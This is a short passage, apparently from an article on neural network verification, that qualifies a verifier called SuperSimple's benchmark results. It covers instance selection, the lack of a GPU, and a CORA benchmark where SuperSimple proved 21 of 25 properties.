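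That zero overstates the difficulty of a typical test image, because the selection favours slow instances and SuperSimple had no graphics processor. On another competition benchmark, from the developers of the verifier CORA, SuperSimple proved 21 of the 25 properties that the best tools could prove. The networks in that benchmark are smaller, and two of the three methods used to train them were designed to make verification easier, though the published results aren't broken down by training method.
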